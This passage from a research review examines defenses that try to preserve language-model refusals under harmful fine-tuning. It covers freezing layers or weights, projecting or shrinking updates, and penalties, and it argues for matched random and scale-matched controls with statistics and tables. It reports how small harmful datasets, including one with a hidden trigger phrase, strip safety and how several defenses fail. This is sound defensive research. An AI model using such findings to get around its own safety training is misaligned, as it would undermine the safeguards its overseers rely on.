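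Other parameters can also take over a function. *Addition by Subtraction* uses this to strengthen safety by gradually removing the neurons most critical for refusal and training the model to refuse again without them, which spreads the behavior to a larger set of neurons. If training can build refusal in neurons that did not previously carry it, it may also be able to build compliance outside a frozen region. Wei and colleagues suggested that this was why freezing safety-critical weights gave little protection in their experiments, even though removing a small set of them had destroyed refusal.

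An ablation may not test the same units that a defense protects. Li and Kim's clearest result is for the 1.3% to 1.4% of units that serve only safety, but their defense froze about 7.5%, mostly units that serve both safety and general ability.

Lee and colleagues cite a precedent from fact editing, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, which examines causal tracing. This form of activation patching corrupts a prompt so that the model no longer recalls a fact, then restores the model's internal state one layer at a time. Tracing found a place where restoring the state was enough to recover the fact, but this did not show where changing the weights would work best.

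## Freezing other layers or neurons of the same size

The matched control tests a freezing defense during training, when the defense has to work, whereas an ablation tests a finished model.

### The four models to compare

The experiment needs four versions of one chat model:

1. The original model shows how many refusals there are to lose.
2. The unprotected model, fine-tuned with nothing frozen, shows how many the data removes.
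3. The defended model trains with the identified region frozen.
4. The matched control trains with the same number of parameters frozen elsewhere.

The three training runs should otherwise be identical, including the data and its order. Lee and colleagues also require the unprotected model's refusal rate to fall to 20% or less. In their low-dose freezing experiments, training on five or ten harmful examples never lowered OLMo-2-13B's refusal rate that far, so the researchers could not judge the defense on that model.

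Matching the number of parameters is easy for whole layers, because the layers of a typical transformer are all the same size. When the identified region consists of single weights or neurons, the control should take as many weights from each matrix in each layer as the region does, which also matches depth. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP holds about two thirds of each layer's weights, so a control drawn at random from the whole model would fall mostly there. If the region lies mostly in attention, a difference between the two runs could come from freezing attention weights in one and MLP weights in the other, and have nothing to do with safety.

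A control band of layers must be at a different depth from the identified band, because the localization claim is about depth. The two bands therefore also differ in everything else that varies with depth, including how well the remaining layers can learn when each band is frozen.

### One control region is a single draw

Suppose the identified region is no better than a region chosen at random. If researchers compare it with m random regions as controls, each of the m + 1 regions is equally likely to preserve the most refusals, so the identified region ranks first by chance with probability 1/(m + 1). This is the smallest one-sided p-value the experiment can produce. It is 0.5 with one control and 0.1 with nine. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 controls, and with exactly 19 the identified region must preserve more refusals than every control. If k controls preserve at least as many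 refusals as the identified region, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1), so one such control among 19 raises it to 0.10.

Retraining the same control with a new random seed doesn't add another draw from the possible control regions. New seeds show whether the difference between two particular regions is larger than training noise, while new placements show whether the identified region is unusual. Seeds also have a minimum number for significance. If the identified region does better than the control in all three of three paired runs, the one-sided p-value is 1/8, and it must do better in five out of five to get below 0.05.

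A model may have too few other bands of layers to serve as controls. The published safety layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct are 6 to 12 of 32 (counting from 0), which leaves only 13 other seven-layer bands that don't overlap them. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 1/14, or about 0.07. Phi-3-mini's layers 11 to 15 leave 19 such five-layer bands, so the minimum is 1/20, or 0.05. A region that covers more than half of the layers has no non-overlapping control of the same size.

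Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, gives a good example of a random control, though it studies general ability, not safety. Aguilar taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B, then measured how much of the model's earlier ability remained, using its lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. Every protected run froze all the attention weights, and most also froze 35.2% of each MLP matrix, chosen either at random or by one of several importance scores. Each condition had nine seeds.

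| MLP weights frozen, besides attention | Accuracy kept | Share of the gain that random freezing also achieves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.356 | |
| Random | 0.426 | |
| RIA, a pruning score | 0.429 | 96% |
| Wanda, a pruning score | 0.458 | 69% |
| Drift-value, Aguilar's own score | 0.502 | 48% |
| Fisher, based on squared gradients | 0.511 | 45% |

All these runs learned the new facts almost perfectly, so none kept its old abilities by failing to learn. Freezing by RIA did no better than freezing at random, but without the random run, RIA would have looked useful for choosing what to freeze. Random freezing also achieved more than two thirds of the gain from freezing by Wanda, one of the two scores that Wei and colleagues used to find safety weights. Drift-value beat random freezing in all nine seeds, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

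Freezing well-chosen neurons may work no better than freezing random ones if trainable neurons still feed into them. In a second experiment, Aguilar froze the neurons in an image classifier that contributed most to the old task. This preserved the task better than freezing random neurons only when the connections from trainable neurons into the frozen ones were also cut. When those connections were kept, freezing the chosen neurons had no clear advantage with 40% of neurons frozen, and did worse than freezing random ones with 70% frozen. The usual freezing defenses for language models keep such connections.

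### Freezing with 100 harmful examples

Lee and colleagues ran the most complete matched comparison on safety so far. They used activation patching to choose which layers to freeze in six chat models from four families, and froze every layer from the bottom up to the transition depth. As a control, they froze the same number of layers from the top. They trained with LoRA on 100 harmful examples, using three seeds per condition, and scored answers to 100 AdvBench prompts per run.

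They also tested the layers that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* had published for four other models. Those runs used full fine-tuning, as the published method does, and the control was an equal number of consecutive layers later in the model. The table gives the range over seeds. All ten original models refused at least 91% of the prompts.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal, unprotected | Refusal, region frozen | Refusal, control | Rated unsafe, unprotected | Rated unsafe, region frozen | Rated unsafe, control |
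|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Region found by patching** | | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0% | 0–1% | 0% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 1–6% | 0–3% | 1–4% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2% | 0–2% | 6–7% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0–1% | 0% | 2–7% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
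| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |
| **Published safety layers** | | | | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 of 32 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% | 92–99% | 90–99% | 94–98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 of 32 | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% | 63–97% | 81–90% | 81–86% |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 of 18 | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% | 85–95% | 66–80% | 78–97% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% | 86–96% | 78–97% | 94–96% |

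Freezing the region found by patching failed to preserve refusals on all six models, as did freezing a control region of the same size. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result, so LoRA did not cause the failure. Because the defense had no benefit, there is no way to calculate what share of its benefit comes from freezing any region of that size.

Freezing the published safety layers preserved refusals no better than freezing the control layers. The published layers came closest to outperforming the control on Gemma-2B, with refusal rates of 12–19% against 4–15%, but refusal was higher with the control layers in one of the three seeds. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusal was slightly higher with the control layers. These tests used explicitly harmful data, which the original evaluation of the published layers did not use.

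When Lee and colleagues froze all but the first or last two layers, the choice did matter on some models, but the choice that preserved more refusals varied between them. After training on 100 harmful examples, OLMo-2-13B still refused 71–78% of harmful prompts when only the last two layers were trainable, but 1–3% when only the first two were. OLMo-2-7B showed a smaller difference in the same direction (33–50% against 1–27%). Qwen2.5-14B showed the opposite pattern, refusing 6–13% when the last two layers were trainable and 14–51% when the first two were. Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly all its refusals in both cases.

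### Smaller doses and the generic share

At lower doses the same defense often worked, which makes it possible to ask how much of the gain came from its location. On Llama-3.1-8B with five harmful examples, refusal was 0–5% without protection, 91–96% with layers 0–17 frozen and 16–24% in the control. The midpoints are 2.5%, 93.5% and 20%, so the generic share is

(20 − 2.5) / (93.5 − 2.5) = 17.5 / 91 = 0.19.

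The control achieved about a fifth of the gain. The next table repeats the calculation for the other models. Lee and colleagues report ranges rather than results for each seed, so the table also gives a plausible span for each share. The low end pairs the control's worst seed with the defense's best, and the high end does the reverse. Both use the midpoint of the unprotected model's range.

| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, unprotected | Refusal, region frozen | Refusal, control | Generic share | Span | Region's layers also frozen in the control |
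|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% | 0% | −4 to 11% | 0 of 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% | 19% | 14 to 24% | 4 of 18 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% | 32% | 19 to 44% | 2 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% | 65% | 42 to 106% | 16 of 32 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% | 93% | 85 to 103% | 32 of 40 |

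The comparison is flawed on the larger models because the region covers so many layers that a control of equal size must overlap it, as the last column shows. Yi's region is layers 0 to 39 and its control is layers 8 to 47, so the control protects 80% of the region it is supposed to leave unprotected. On Qwen, the control protects 50% of the region. The generic share rises almost in step with this overlap, so the difference between Tulu, where location seems to explain the whole gain, and Yi, where it seems to explain almost none, can't be taken at face value.

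The high shares on Qwen and Yi are therefore poor evidence for generic regularization. Both runs would preserve refusals if some of the layers frozen in both carry the safety behavior. They would also do so if any restraint on training is enough, because each run leaves only a third of Qwen's layers or a sixth of Yi's free to train. Lee and colleagues call the Yi comparison uninterpretable because the control also worked. Testing a smaller region against layers outside it could distinguish the two explanations.

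In the other three models, the control layers overlap little or not at all with the identified layers, and freezing them achieved between none and a third of the gain. This is good evidence that freezing the lower half of these models protects refusal better than freezing the upper half. It is weaker evidence that the identified layers are special, because each model had only one control placement. Freezing the lower half might preserve many other behaviors just as well, or freezing a scattered set of 16 layers might protect refusal as much. The shares also can't be used to rank the models by how localized their safety is, because they were measured with different numbers of harmful examples, as some models take more to damage than others.

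The advantage disappears quickly as the dose rises. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defense still held at ten harmful examples and had collapsed by 25.

A mixed dataset is closer to what a company that offers fine-tuning would receive. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, of which five were harmful and the rest came from an ordinary task. The refusal rate was 0–10% without protection, 74–92% with layers 0–17 frozen, and 2–6% in the control. The control did no better than the unprotected model, so the generic share is about zero. With 15 harmful examples, the refusal rate fell to 8–14% in the protected model and 0–2% in the other two. With 35, it was at most 4% in all three.

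Each model's learning of the ordinary task was also measured in these runs, using the average negative log-likelihood of correct answers it had not trained on (lower is better). The original model scored 1.94. In the 5% mixture, the unprotected model reached 1.44–1.53, the defended model 1.52–1.56 and the control 1.35–1.37. The control therefore learned the task best, even though its freeze was the same size as the defense's. Slower learning might explain a little of the defense's advantage, but it can hardly explain most of it. Comparing the midpoints of the ranges, the defended model made about 88% of the unprotected model's improvement on the task and refused 83% of harmful prompts, compared with 5% for the unprotected model.

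### When the scorers disagree

At 100 harmful examples, neither freeze had any effect as measured by refusal phrases. But in all six models with a region found by patching, Llama-Guard rated fewer answers unsafe when that region was frozen. On OLMo-2-13B, the unsafe rate fell from 89–95% to 23–63%, while the control stayed at 89–96%.

For this measure, the generic share uses the reduction in unsafe answers as the gain. By midpoints, the control achieved at most 11% of the reduction on five of the six models. It achieved 59% on Qwen2.5-14B, where it again shares half of the region. Yi's control shares 80% of the region but did not reduce unsafe answers. The difference on Yi must therefore come from which eight layers were left to train, the top eight in the defended model or the bottom eight in the control.

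Lee and colleagues examined the cause of the disagreement. Among 1,800 answers from the six defended models, 535 contained no recognized refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama-Guard, compared with 131 from the unprotected models. The 535 answers had a median length of 55 words, only one failed the checks for broken text, and 360 included a legal or ethical warning. A typical answer repeated the request and then called it illegal and unethical, which is no more useful than a refusal to someone seeking harmful instructions.

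Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B tests whether the defended model was less harmful only because it had learned less. The defended model fitted the harmful examples about as well as the unprotected model, with a final training loss of 0.14–0.16 against 0.13–0.17. But Llama-Guard rated 67–85% of its answers unsafe, against 96–98% for the unprotected model. The control had a much higher loss, 0.39–0.42, and an unsafe rate of 96–98%. It therefore learned the harmful data less well than the defended model but was more harmful, which is the opposite of what generic regularization predicts.

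Which of the two freezes looks safer can depend on the scorer. With all but two layers of Qwen2.5-14B frozen, refusal-phrase matching counted 14–51% of answers as refusals when the first two layers were trainable and 6–13% when the last two were. But Llama-Guard rated 41–72% of answers unsafe when the first two were trainable and 0–3% when the last two were.

A study should therefore report both scores for all four models and decide in advance which score tests its claim. Checking for refusal phrases is appropriate if the claim is about refusal, but a judge of harmful content is better if the claim is about safety more broadly. On Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, the choice makes little difference at 100 examples, since 89–92% of the defended model's answers were still unsafe.

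### The same layers under other training data

Freezing the published safety layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, layers 6 to 14, worked better than freezing the layers below or above them when the model was trained to understand images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, after filtering unsafe text and pictures out of the training data. They used Llama-Guard to score the model's answers to harmful requests.

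| Layers frozen | Number of layers | Harmful answers, text requests | Harmful answers, requests with images | Refusals of harmless questions | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 6 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 9 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 17 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3% |

Of the three groups, only the middle layers reduced harmful answers when frozen. Layers 0 to 5 are a weak control because that group has a third fewer layers than the defense freezes. Layers 15 to 31 are a stricter test than a control of equal size, because freezing them restricted almost twice as many layers as the defense and badly hurt learning of the image tasks. It still preserved no safety. If limiting training were enough to preserve safety, this model should have been the safest of the four.

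This is the strongest evidence for the published layers among the matched or nearly matched comparisons, but freezing them only partly preserved the model's safety. The original language model answered 10.4% of the harmful text requests, so freezing layers 6 to 14 prevented only about 36% of the increase seen without protection. The baseline is also uncertain, because the paper's main results report 54.4% for the unprotected model, while the freezing comparison reports 58.6%. Using the lower figure reduces the benefit from 17 points to 13, although both controls still look worse than no protection.

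Lee and colleagues froze the same nine layers of the same model and found no advantage over a control. They trained only on harmful examples, whereas the image data had been filtered for safety. Freezing a band of layers may therefore slow the accidental loss of safety without protecting against training that directly rewards harmful answers. A result from one kind of data shouldn't be used to confirm or reject a defense against the other.

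Freezing layers chosen by a different search only partly outperformed freezing control layers. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) looked for layers whose internal vectors differ most from those of neighboring layers, a general property of the model that involves no safety data. They froze the five layers with the largest differences or, as a control, the five with the smallest, and trained on 107 harmful instructions. Half of these contained a hidden trigger phrase and had harmful answers, and the other half had safe answers. They then used GPT-4 to measure how often the models produced clearly harmful answers.

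| Model | Unprotected | Five chosen layers frozen | Five control layers frozen | Generic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 9.0% | 17.7% | 67% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 2.2% | 12.7% | 47% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3% | 42.7% | 51.7% | 72% |

Freezing the control layers halved the rate of harmful answers on Llama-2-7B-Chat, although the paper calls it ineffective. Across the three models, it achieved about 50% to 70% of the gain from freezing the safety layers. Freezing random layers might well have achieved more, because the control layers were the ones that fine-tuning would have changed least anyway.

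The remaining advantage may not be specific to safety either. In another experiment, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues trained only the five chosen layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary data, and the model learned faster than when they trained only the five control layers. If the chosen layers contribute more to learning in general, freezing them would also slow the learning of a hidden trigger.

### Freezing without a matched control

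Freezing parameters sometimes protects safety even when they were chosen for another purpose. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied why models seem to forget old tasks when they learn new ones. In experiments with invented biographies, they traced much of this loss to changes in the bottom layers, so they proposed freezing those layers and the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors.

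Zheng and colleagues then tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with Qi and colleagues' dataset of ten examples that teach the model to present itself as absolutely obedient. Without protection, the model complied with 99.8% of harmful requests. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced this to 79.6%, and freezing the bottom six to 1.15%. Zheng and colleagues had not searched for safety parameters, and they say they are not proposing the freeze as a defense against attacks.

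Freezing the bottom six layers (0 to 5) left all the published safety layers (6 to 14) free to change. Protecting those layers was evidently not necessary to keep refusals after ten examples of this kind. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety is localized in layers 6 to 14, unless changes in the bottom layers disrupted the signals reaching them. It is also hard to explain by generic regularization, since freezing three layers helped much less than freezing six. Choosing between these explanations would require freezing six middle layers and six top layers under the same conditions.

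The result also conflicts with the image study, in which the same model gave slightly more harmful answers after training with layers 0 to 5 frozen than with no protection. The studies differ in the amount of training, ten short examples against a full course of image training, and Zheng and colleagues also froze the input embeddings. Neither study alone is enough to establish whether the bottom layers are the right place to freeze.

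For individual weights, the main published evidence is a table from Wei and colleagues that has no matched control. They froze increasing shares of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, starting with those most important for safety, and trained the model on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 harmful prompts.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
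|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 50 or 100 examples, freezing nearly half of the weights made no difference, and freezing two thirds lowered attack success by only 5 or 6 points. Since the defense failed in these cases, a control that froze other layers or neurons of the same size could add little. A control would be more useful with 10 examples, where attack success fell by 30 points and the table cannot show why.

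The pattern in that column suggests that the total amount of freezing mattered more than how the safety scores ranked the weights, but only a random control can confirm this. If the scores had found the weights that matter, freezing the first 9.61% should have helped the most. It lowered attack success by only one point, well within the error of about 5 points for a rate near 50% on 100 prompts. Freezing the next 9.61% lowered it by 12 points, and the last step, from 48% to 67% of all weights, lowered it by another 11.

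Wei and colleagues used random sets as a baseline when they pruned weights, so the same could be done here for freezing. Each random draw would require five more short training runs on ten examples, one for each of the five levels, with the same number of weights frozen in each matrix. The 19 draws needed for a p-value of 0.05 would take 95 runs.

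## Separating location from the size of the update

Two runs that freeze the same number of parameters can end at different distances from the original model. Projection defenses have a similar problem, because a projection could preserve refusals just by making the update smaller.

### How projection changes an update

Let P be the projection of one matrix's update ΔW onto a subspace. The energy kept is the share of the squared norm that survives:

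E = ‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖².

The surviving share of the norm itself is r = √E. A random subspace with k of the d available dimensions keeps k/d of the energy on average, so a quarter of the dimensions leaves half the norm. The scale-matched control multiplies the whole update by the same factor:

ΔW_scaled = r · ΔW.

Projection also changes the update's direction, while shrinking does not. The inner product of ΔW and PΔW equals ‖PΔW‖², so the projected update is r²ΔW plus a component orthogonal to ΔW. At r = 0.5, projection keeps a quarter of the update along its original direction, while shrinking keeps half.

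That holds for every true projection, including one onto random directions. If harm depends mainly on how much of the original update remains, a random projection will look safer than shrinking the update to the same norm. Beating the scale-matched control therefore shows that changing the update's direction helped, but not that the defense's particular directions were the right ones.

### Shrinking as a defense

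Shrinking a fine-tuning update can restore refusals because the model refuses whenever its refusal gap is above zero. Suppose the full update lowers the gap from +3 to −5, and the gap changes in proportion to the update. At a fraction λ of the update, the gap is 3 − 8λ, so the model refuses when λ is below 0.375. Whether it still does its new task at that fraction depends on how much of the update the task requires.

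Some published defenses amount to this. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) averages the weights of the original aligned model and the fine-tuned one:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_original + λθ_tuned = θ_original + λ(θ_tuned − θ_original).

The second form shows that this average is the original model plus a scaled-down update. The paper reports that averaging greatly reduces the loss of safety, preserves performance on the new task and needs no extra data. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers, and its best results on school mathematics came from giving the fine-tuned model a weight of 0.6 to 0.9. If the other model in the merge is the one fine-tuning started from, those layers keep 60% to 90% of their update.

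Gentler training can also help. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) chose a better learning rate, batch size and number of training steps, which reduced unsafe answers, measured by keyword matching, from 16% to about 5%. The models did their new tasks as well as before. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005 and suggests a lower rate as a simple mitigation.

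Of these methods, only SafeMERGE chooses where to intervene. If a localized defense beats only an unprotected run with a high learning rate, its advantage may therefore come only from that run's poor settings. The unprotected run should use the settings a careful practitioner would choose for the task, and a copy with a scaled-down update requires no further training.

### Four controls for a projection

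The following controls are roughly in order of strictness:

1. **A random subspace of equal dimension** tests whether any k directions would do. It may leave a larger or smaller update than the defense does.
2. **A random subspace leaving equal norm** removes that difference. The researcher projects the update onto random directions and then multiplies the result by a constant until its norm equals the defense's.
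3. **The scale-matched control** tests whether the projection does anything besides shrinking.
4. **A comparison at equal task performance** adjusts the strength of the defense and of the control until both models do the new task equally well, and only then compares refusals.

A defense can pass one of the two equal-norm controls and fail the other, so a study should run both. It should also match the norm separately for each matrix, because a control that matches only the total norm may leave a large update in layers where the defense left almost none.

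Removing the same number of directions from two copies of an update can remove very different amounts of it. After a short run of harmful fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues removed the two strongest singular directions from each matrix's update. This restored refusal to between 76% and 100% on four models, while removing two random directions never raised it above 26%. But in comparable runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the two strongest of the update's 16 directions held about 60% of its energy (squared norm), whereas two random ones would hold an eighth on average. Removing the strongest two therefore leaves about 63% of the update's norm, while removing two random ones leaves about 94%. Lee and colleagues note that the comparison does not isolate an effect of direction.

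### Random subspaces against alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues compared their candidate safety subspace, the strongest directions of the alignment update, with two random controls. For the Random-K control, they drew the same number of directions at random from that update. For the Random control, they took them from a matrix of random numbers. They ran the comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5.

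They first fine-tuned separate copies of each model on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful examples. At each rank, all three kinds of subspace kept about the same energy for both useful and harmful updates, so neither kind of update was concentrated in the alignment directions. This also means that these controls approximately match the defense in norm as well as in dimension.

The strongest alignment directions influenced behavior more than the controls did. Keeping the part of an update that lay along them preserved more of the accuracy gained from a mathematics update and more of the harm from a harmful one. The difference was sometimes small. On Llama-3.2-1B, with three quarters of the directions kept, GPT-4o-mini rated the model's harmfulness 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for the two controls.

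A second experiment mixed the two kinds of data, with harmful examples making up a fifth of the total. The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions and discarding the rest of the update. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, and harmfulness on the same five-point scale.

| Part of the update kept | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B harmfulness | 3B accuracy | 3B harmfulness | 7B accuracy | 7B harmfulness |
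|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47% | 1.55 | 61% | 1.47 | 74% | 1.30 |
| Strongest half of alignment directions | 55% | 1.80 | 65% | 1.69 | 75% | 1.60 |
| Random-K half | 53% | 1.63 | 64% | 1.62 | 76% | 1.46 |
| Random half | 52% | 1.68 | 64% | 1.57 | 75% | 1.48 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 | 73% | 1.99 | 81% | 1.96 |

Keeping the strongest alignment directions preserved 41% to 45% of the rise in harmfulness, while the random halves preserved 13% to 29%. A defense that keeps only the part of the update along the alignment directions needs those directions to preserve less of the rise than random ones do. At similar energy, random directions would have been safer on all three models, though accuracy would have been up to three points lower.

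Ponkshe and colleagues found that removing the alignment directions instead worked no better. As they removed more of them, harmfulness fell about as fast as it did with random directions, but accuracy on the useful task fell faster. No single layer separated safety from general learning.

Keeping 99% of the directions in the 7B model lowered harmfulness from 1.96 to 1.67 and accuracy from 81% to 78%, which is a lot for a cut of 1%. This could be because Ponkshe and colleagues set k, the number of directions kept, as a fraction of the matrix's shorter side, while the directions lie in a space whose dimension is the number of rows. For a matrix with 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, 99% means 4,055 directions out of 11,008. A random subspace of that size keeps only 37% of the energy and 61% of the norm. Reports should therefore give the energy kept for each matrix as well as the fraction of directions.

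### Equal shrinkage against a Safe LoRA-style projection

Lee and colleagues ran the scale-matched control on Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied each fine-tuning update by an operator built, as in Safe LoRA, from the difference V between the aligned and base weights. Their main version was

C = VVᵀ / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of V. This is not a true projection. It keeps the part of the update along V's strongest direction at full size and multiplies the part along any weaker direction by (σᵢ/σ₁)². A direction with a third of the top strength keeps only a ninth of its part, so the operator shrinks most updates severely.

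The control multiplied every matrix's update by ‖CΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖. The table shows refusal rates after two ordinary attacks with 100 harmful examples, over three seeds.

| Repair | Share of norm left | Refusal, attack on all matrices | Refusal, attack on attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection of all updates | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Scale-matched control | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% |
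| Projection below a similarity of 0.7 only | 17–31% | 52–80% | 6–12% |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% |

Using the midpoints of the seed ranges, the control achieves 68% (63/92) of the projection defense's gain against the attack on all matrices and 56% (49/87) against the attack on attention. Pairing the control's worst seed with the defense's best, and the reverse, gives ranges of 50% to 89% and 30% to 88%. More than half of the apparent benefit probably came from making the update smaller. The defense still did better against both attacks, since even its worst seed restored more refusals than the control's best.

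The random subspace is a poor comparison because it left about three to six times as much of the update's norm as the projection did, and that difference alone could explain its low refusal rates. Multiplying the randomly projected updates by about 0.3 would have matched the norms and could plausibly have restored refusal as well as the defense did. A true random projection with 44% of the norm contains about 19% of the original update. Shrinking it to 12% of the norm would leave only about 5% of the original update, compared with 12% in the scale-matched control.

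The Safe LoRA-style projection outperformed plain shrinkage, but in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments the alignment directions preserved more harm than random ones. Both results can be true if turning an update away from its original direction reduces harm, whichever subspace it turns toward. Because the studies differ in models, operators and data, settling the question would require running a random-subspace projection of equal norm alongside the other arms.

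Lee and colleagues also tested two attackers who had adapted their training to a related repair. Against both, the projection and the scale-matched control restored refusal to the same range, above 90%, so the generic share was about 100%. A random subspace did equally well against one attacker. The updates in these attacks had little more than a third of the norm of an ordinary update, so there was less to undo. But before any repair, they had removed refusal almost as completely as the larger updates did. The norm is therefore not a reliable measure of harm when updates come from different kinds of training.

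The successful projection left at most 17% of the update's norm, or 3% of its energy. The training data in this test was entirely harmful, so the test did not measure how much of a useful skill would survive. Milder settings were much less effective. When the projection applied only to updates with a similarity below 0.5, refusal stayed at 0% to 4% after both attacks.

### Size under freezing

Freezing limits which weights can change, but the remaining weights can change more to compensate. Lee and colleagues measured this by freezing more and more layers of Llama-3.1-8B from the bottom up. With only the top four of 32 layers trainable, the total norm of the update fell to 0.55 of the unrestricted run's, while the mean norm per trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times its previous value.

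These two figures are consistent. If all layers had started with equal shares and the four trainable layers had changed no more than before, the total norm would have been √(4/32), or 0.35, of its value without the freeze. Extra movement in the top layers made up over a quarter of the shortfall. Freezing seven eighths of the layers therefore reduces the model's total movement by less than half.

A scale-matched control for this freeze would multiply every matrix of the unprotected update by 0.55. It can match only the update's total size, because the defense leaves the frozen layers unchanged. If the shrunken update preserved as many refusals as the freeze, the choice of which layers to freeze would have added nothing.

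Norms also help interpret the matched freezes described earlier. In the full fine-tuning runs, freezing the lower 18 layers reduced the share of unsafe answers, while freezing the upper 18 did not. The mean update in the trainable matrices was 1.09 to 1.25 times the unrestricted value with the lower layers frozen and 1.14 to 1.28 times with the upper layers frozen. Both freezes left 14 layers trainable and the updates were about equally large, so size cannot explain much of the difference in unsafe answers.

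Such measurements depend on numerical precision. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, describes early runs that stored the weights in bf16, a format with eight significant bits. Between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, because each step was too small to change the rounded value. A study that compares norms should keep the weights at higher precision and report what share of the trainable weights changed.

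### Penalties on movement

Another way to limit an update is to add a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ are the starting weights. This restrains every parameter equally and uses no information about safety, so it is a direct test of generic regularization. The researcher raises λ until the final norm equals that of the defended run.

A penalty is often a better match for freezing than shrinking the update after training, because the optimizer can fit the data within the limits set by a penalty or a freeze but cannot adjust to shrinking that happens later. For a projection applied to a finished update, the scale-matched control is the closer comparison.

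The main danger is that a penalty may work by preventing the model from learning. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, applied such a penalty while training Qwen2.5-32B to write insecure code. As the penalty weight λ rose to 0.01, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. But researchers studying refusal could get the same result and mistake a model that had learned nothing for one that a defense had protected.

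Their other experiments include controls that safety-subspace studies need. In one, they blocked a direction associated with misbehavior while training the model, then removed the block for testing. Across three seeds, 0.8% to 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% to 10.0% when they blocked a random direction of the same norm. In the main run, the model wrote insecure code at similar rates under the two conditions (8.0% and 10.4%), so it had still learned most of the narrow task.

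Another experiment trained the model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misbehavior direction. On average, this raised misaligned answers from 19% without steering to 28%, while steering away from a random direction of equal norm lowered them to 12%. The choice of direction clearly mattered, but the effect was the opposite of what a defender would expect. The drop with the random direction is consistent with generic regularization.

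Penalties can also target particular directions. *AsFT* (2025) penalizes the part of the update that lies outside the alignment direction. Harmfulness fell as this penalty grew, and accuracy on the new task held up. Penalizing the part along the alignment direction instead left harmfulness high at every strength. These results support the choice of direction, but interpreting them also requires the norm of the update under each penalty. If the alignment direction accounts for only a small part of the update, the first penalty restrains nearly the whole update and the second restrains very little.

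A penalty can apply to the model's outputs instead of its weights. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that, under harmful fine-tuning, a weak penalty on drift across all tokens failed to preserve the model's confidence in the tokens that matter for safety. Its method therefore penalizes drift more strongly on those tokens. This localizes safety in particular tokens rather than weights, and testing it requires an equivalent control that applies the same extra penalty to an equal number of other tokens.

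### Comparing models that learned equally well

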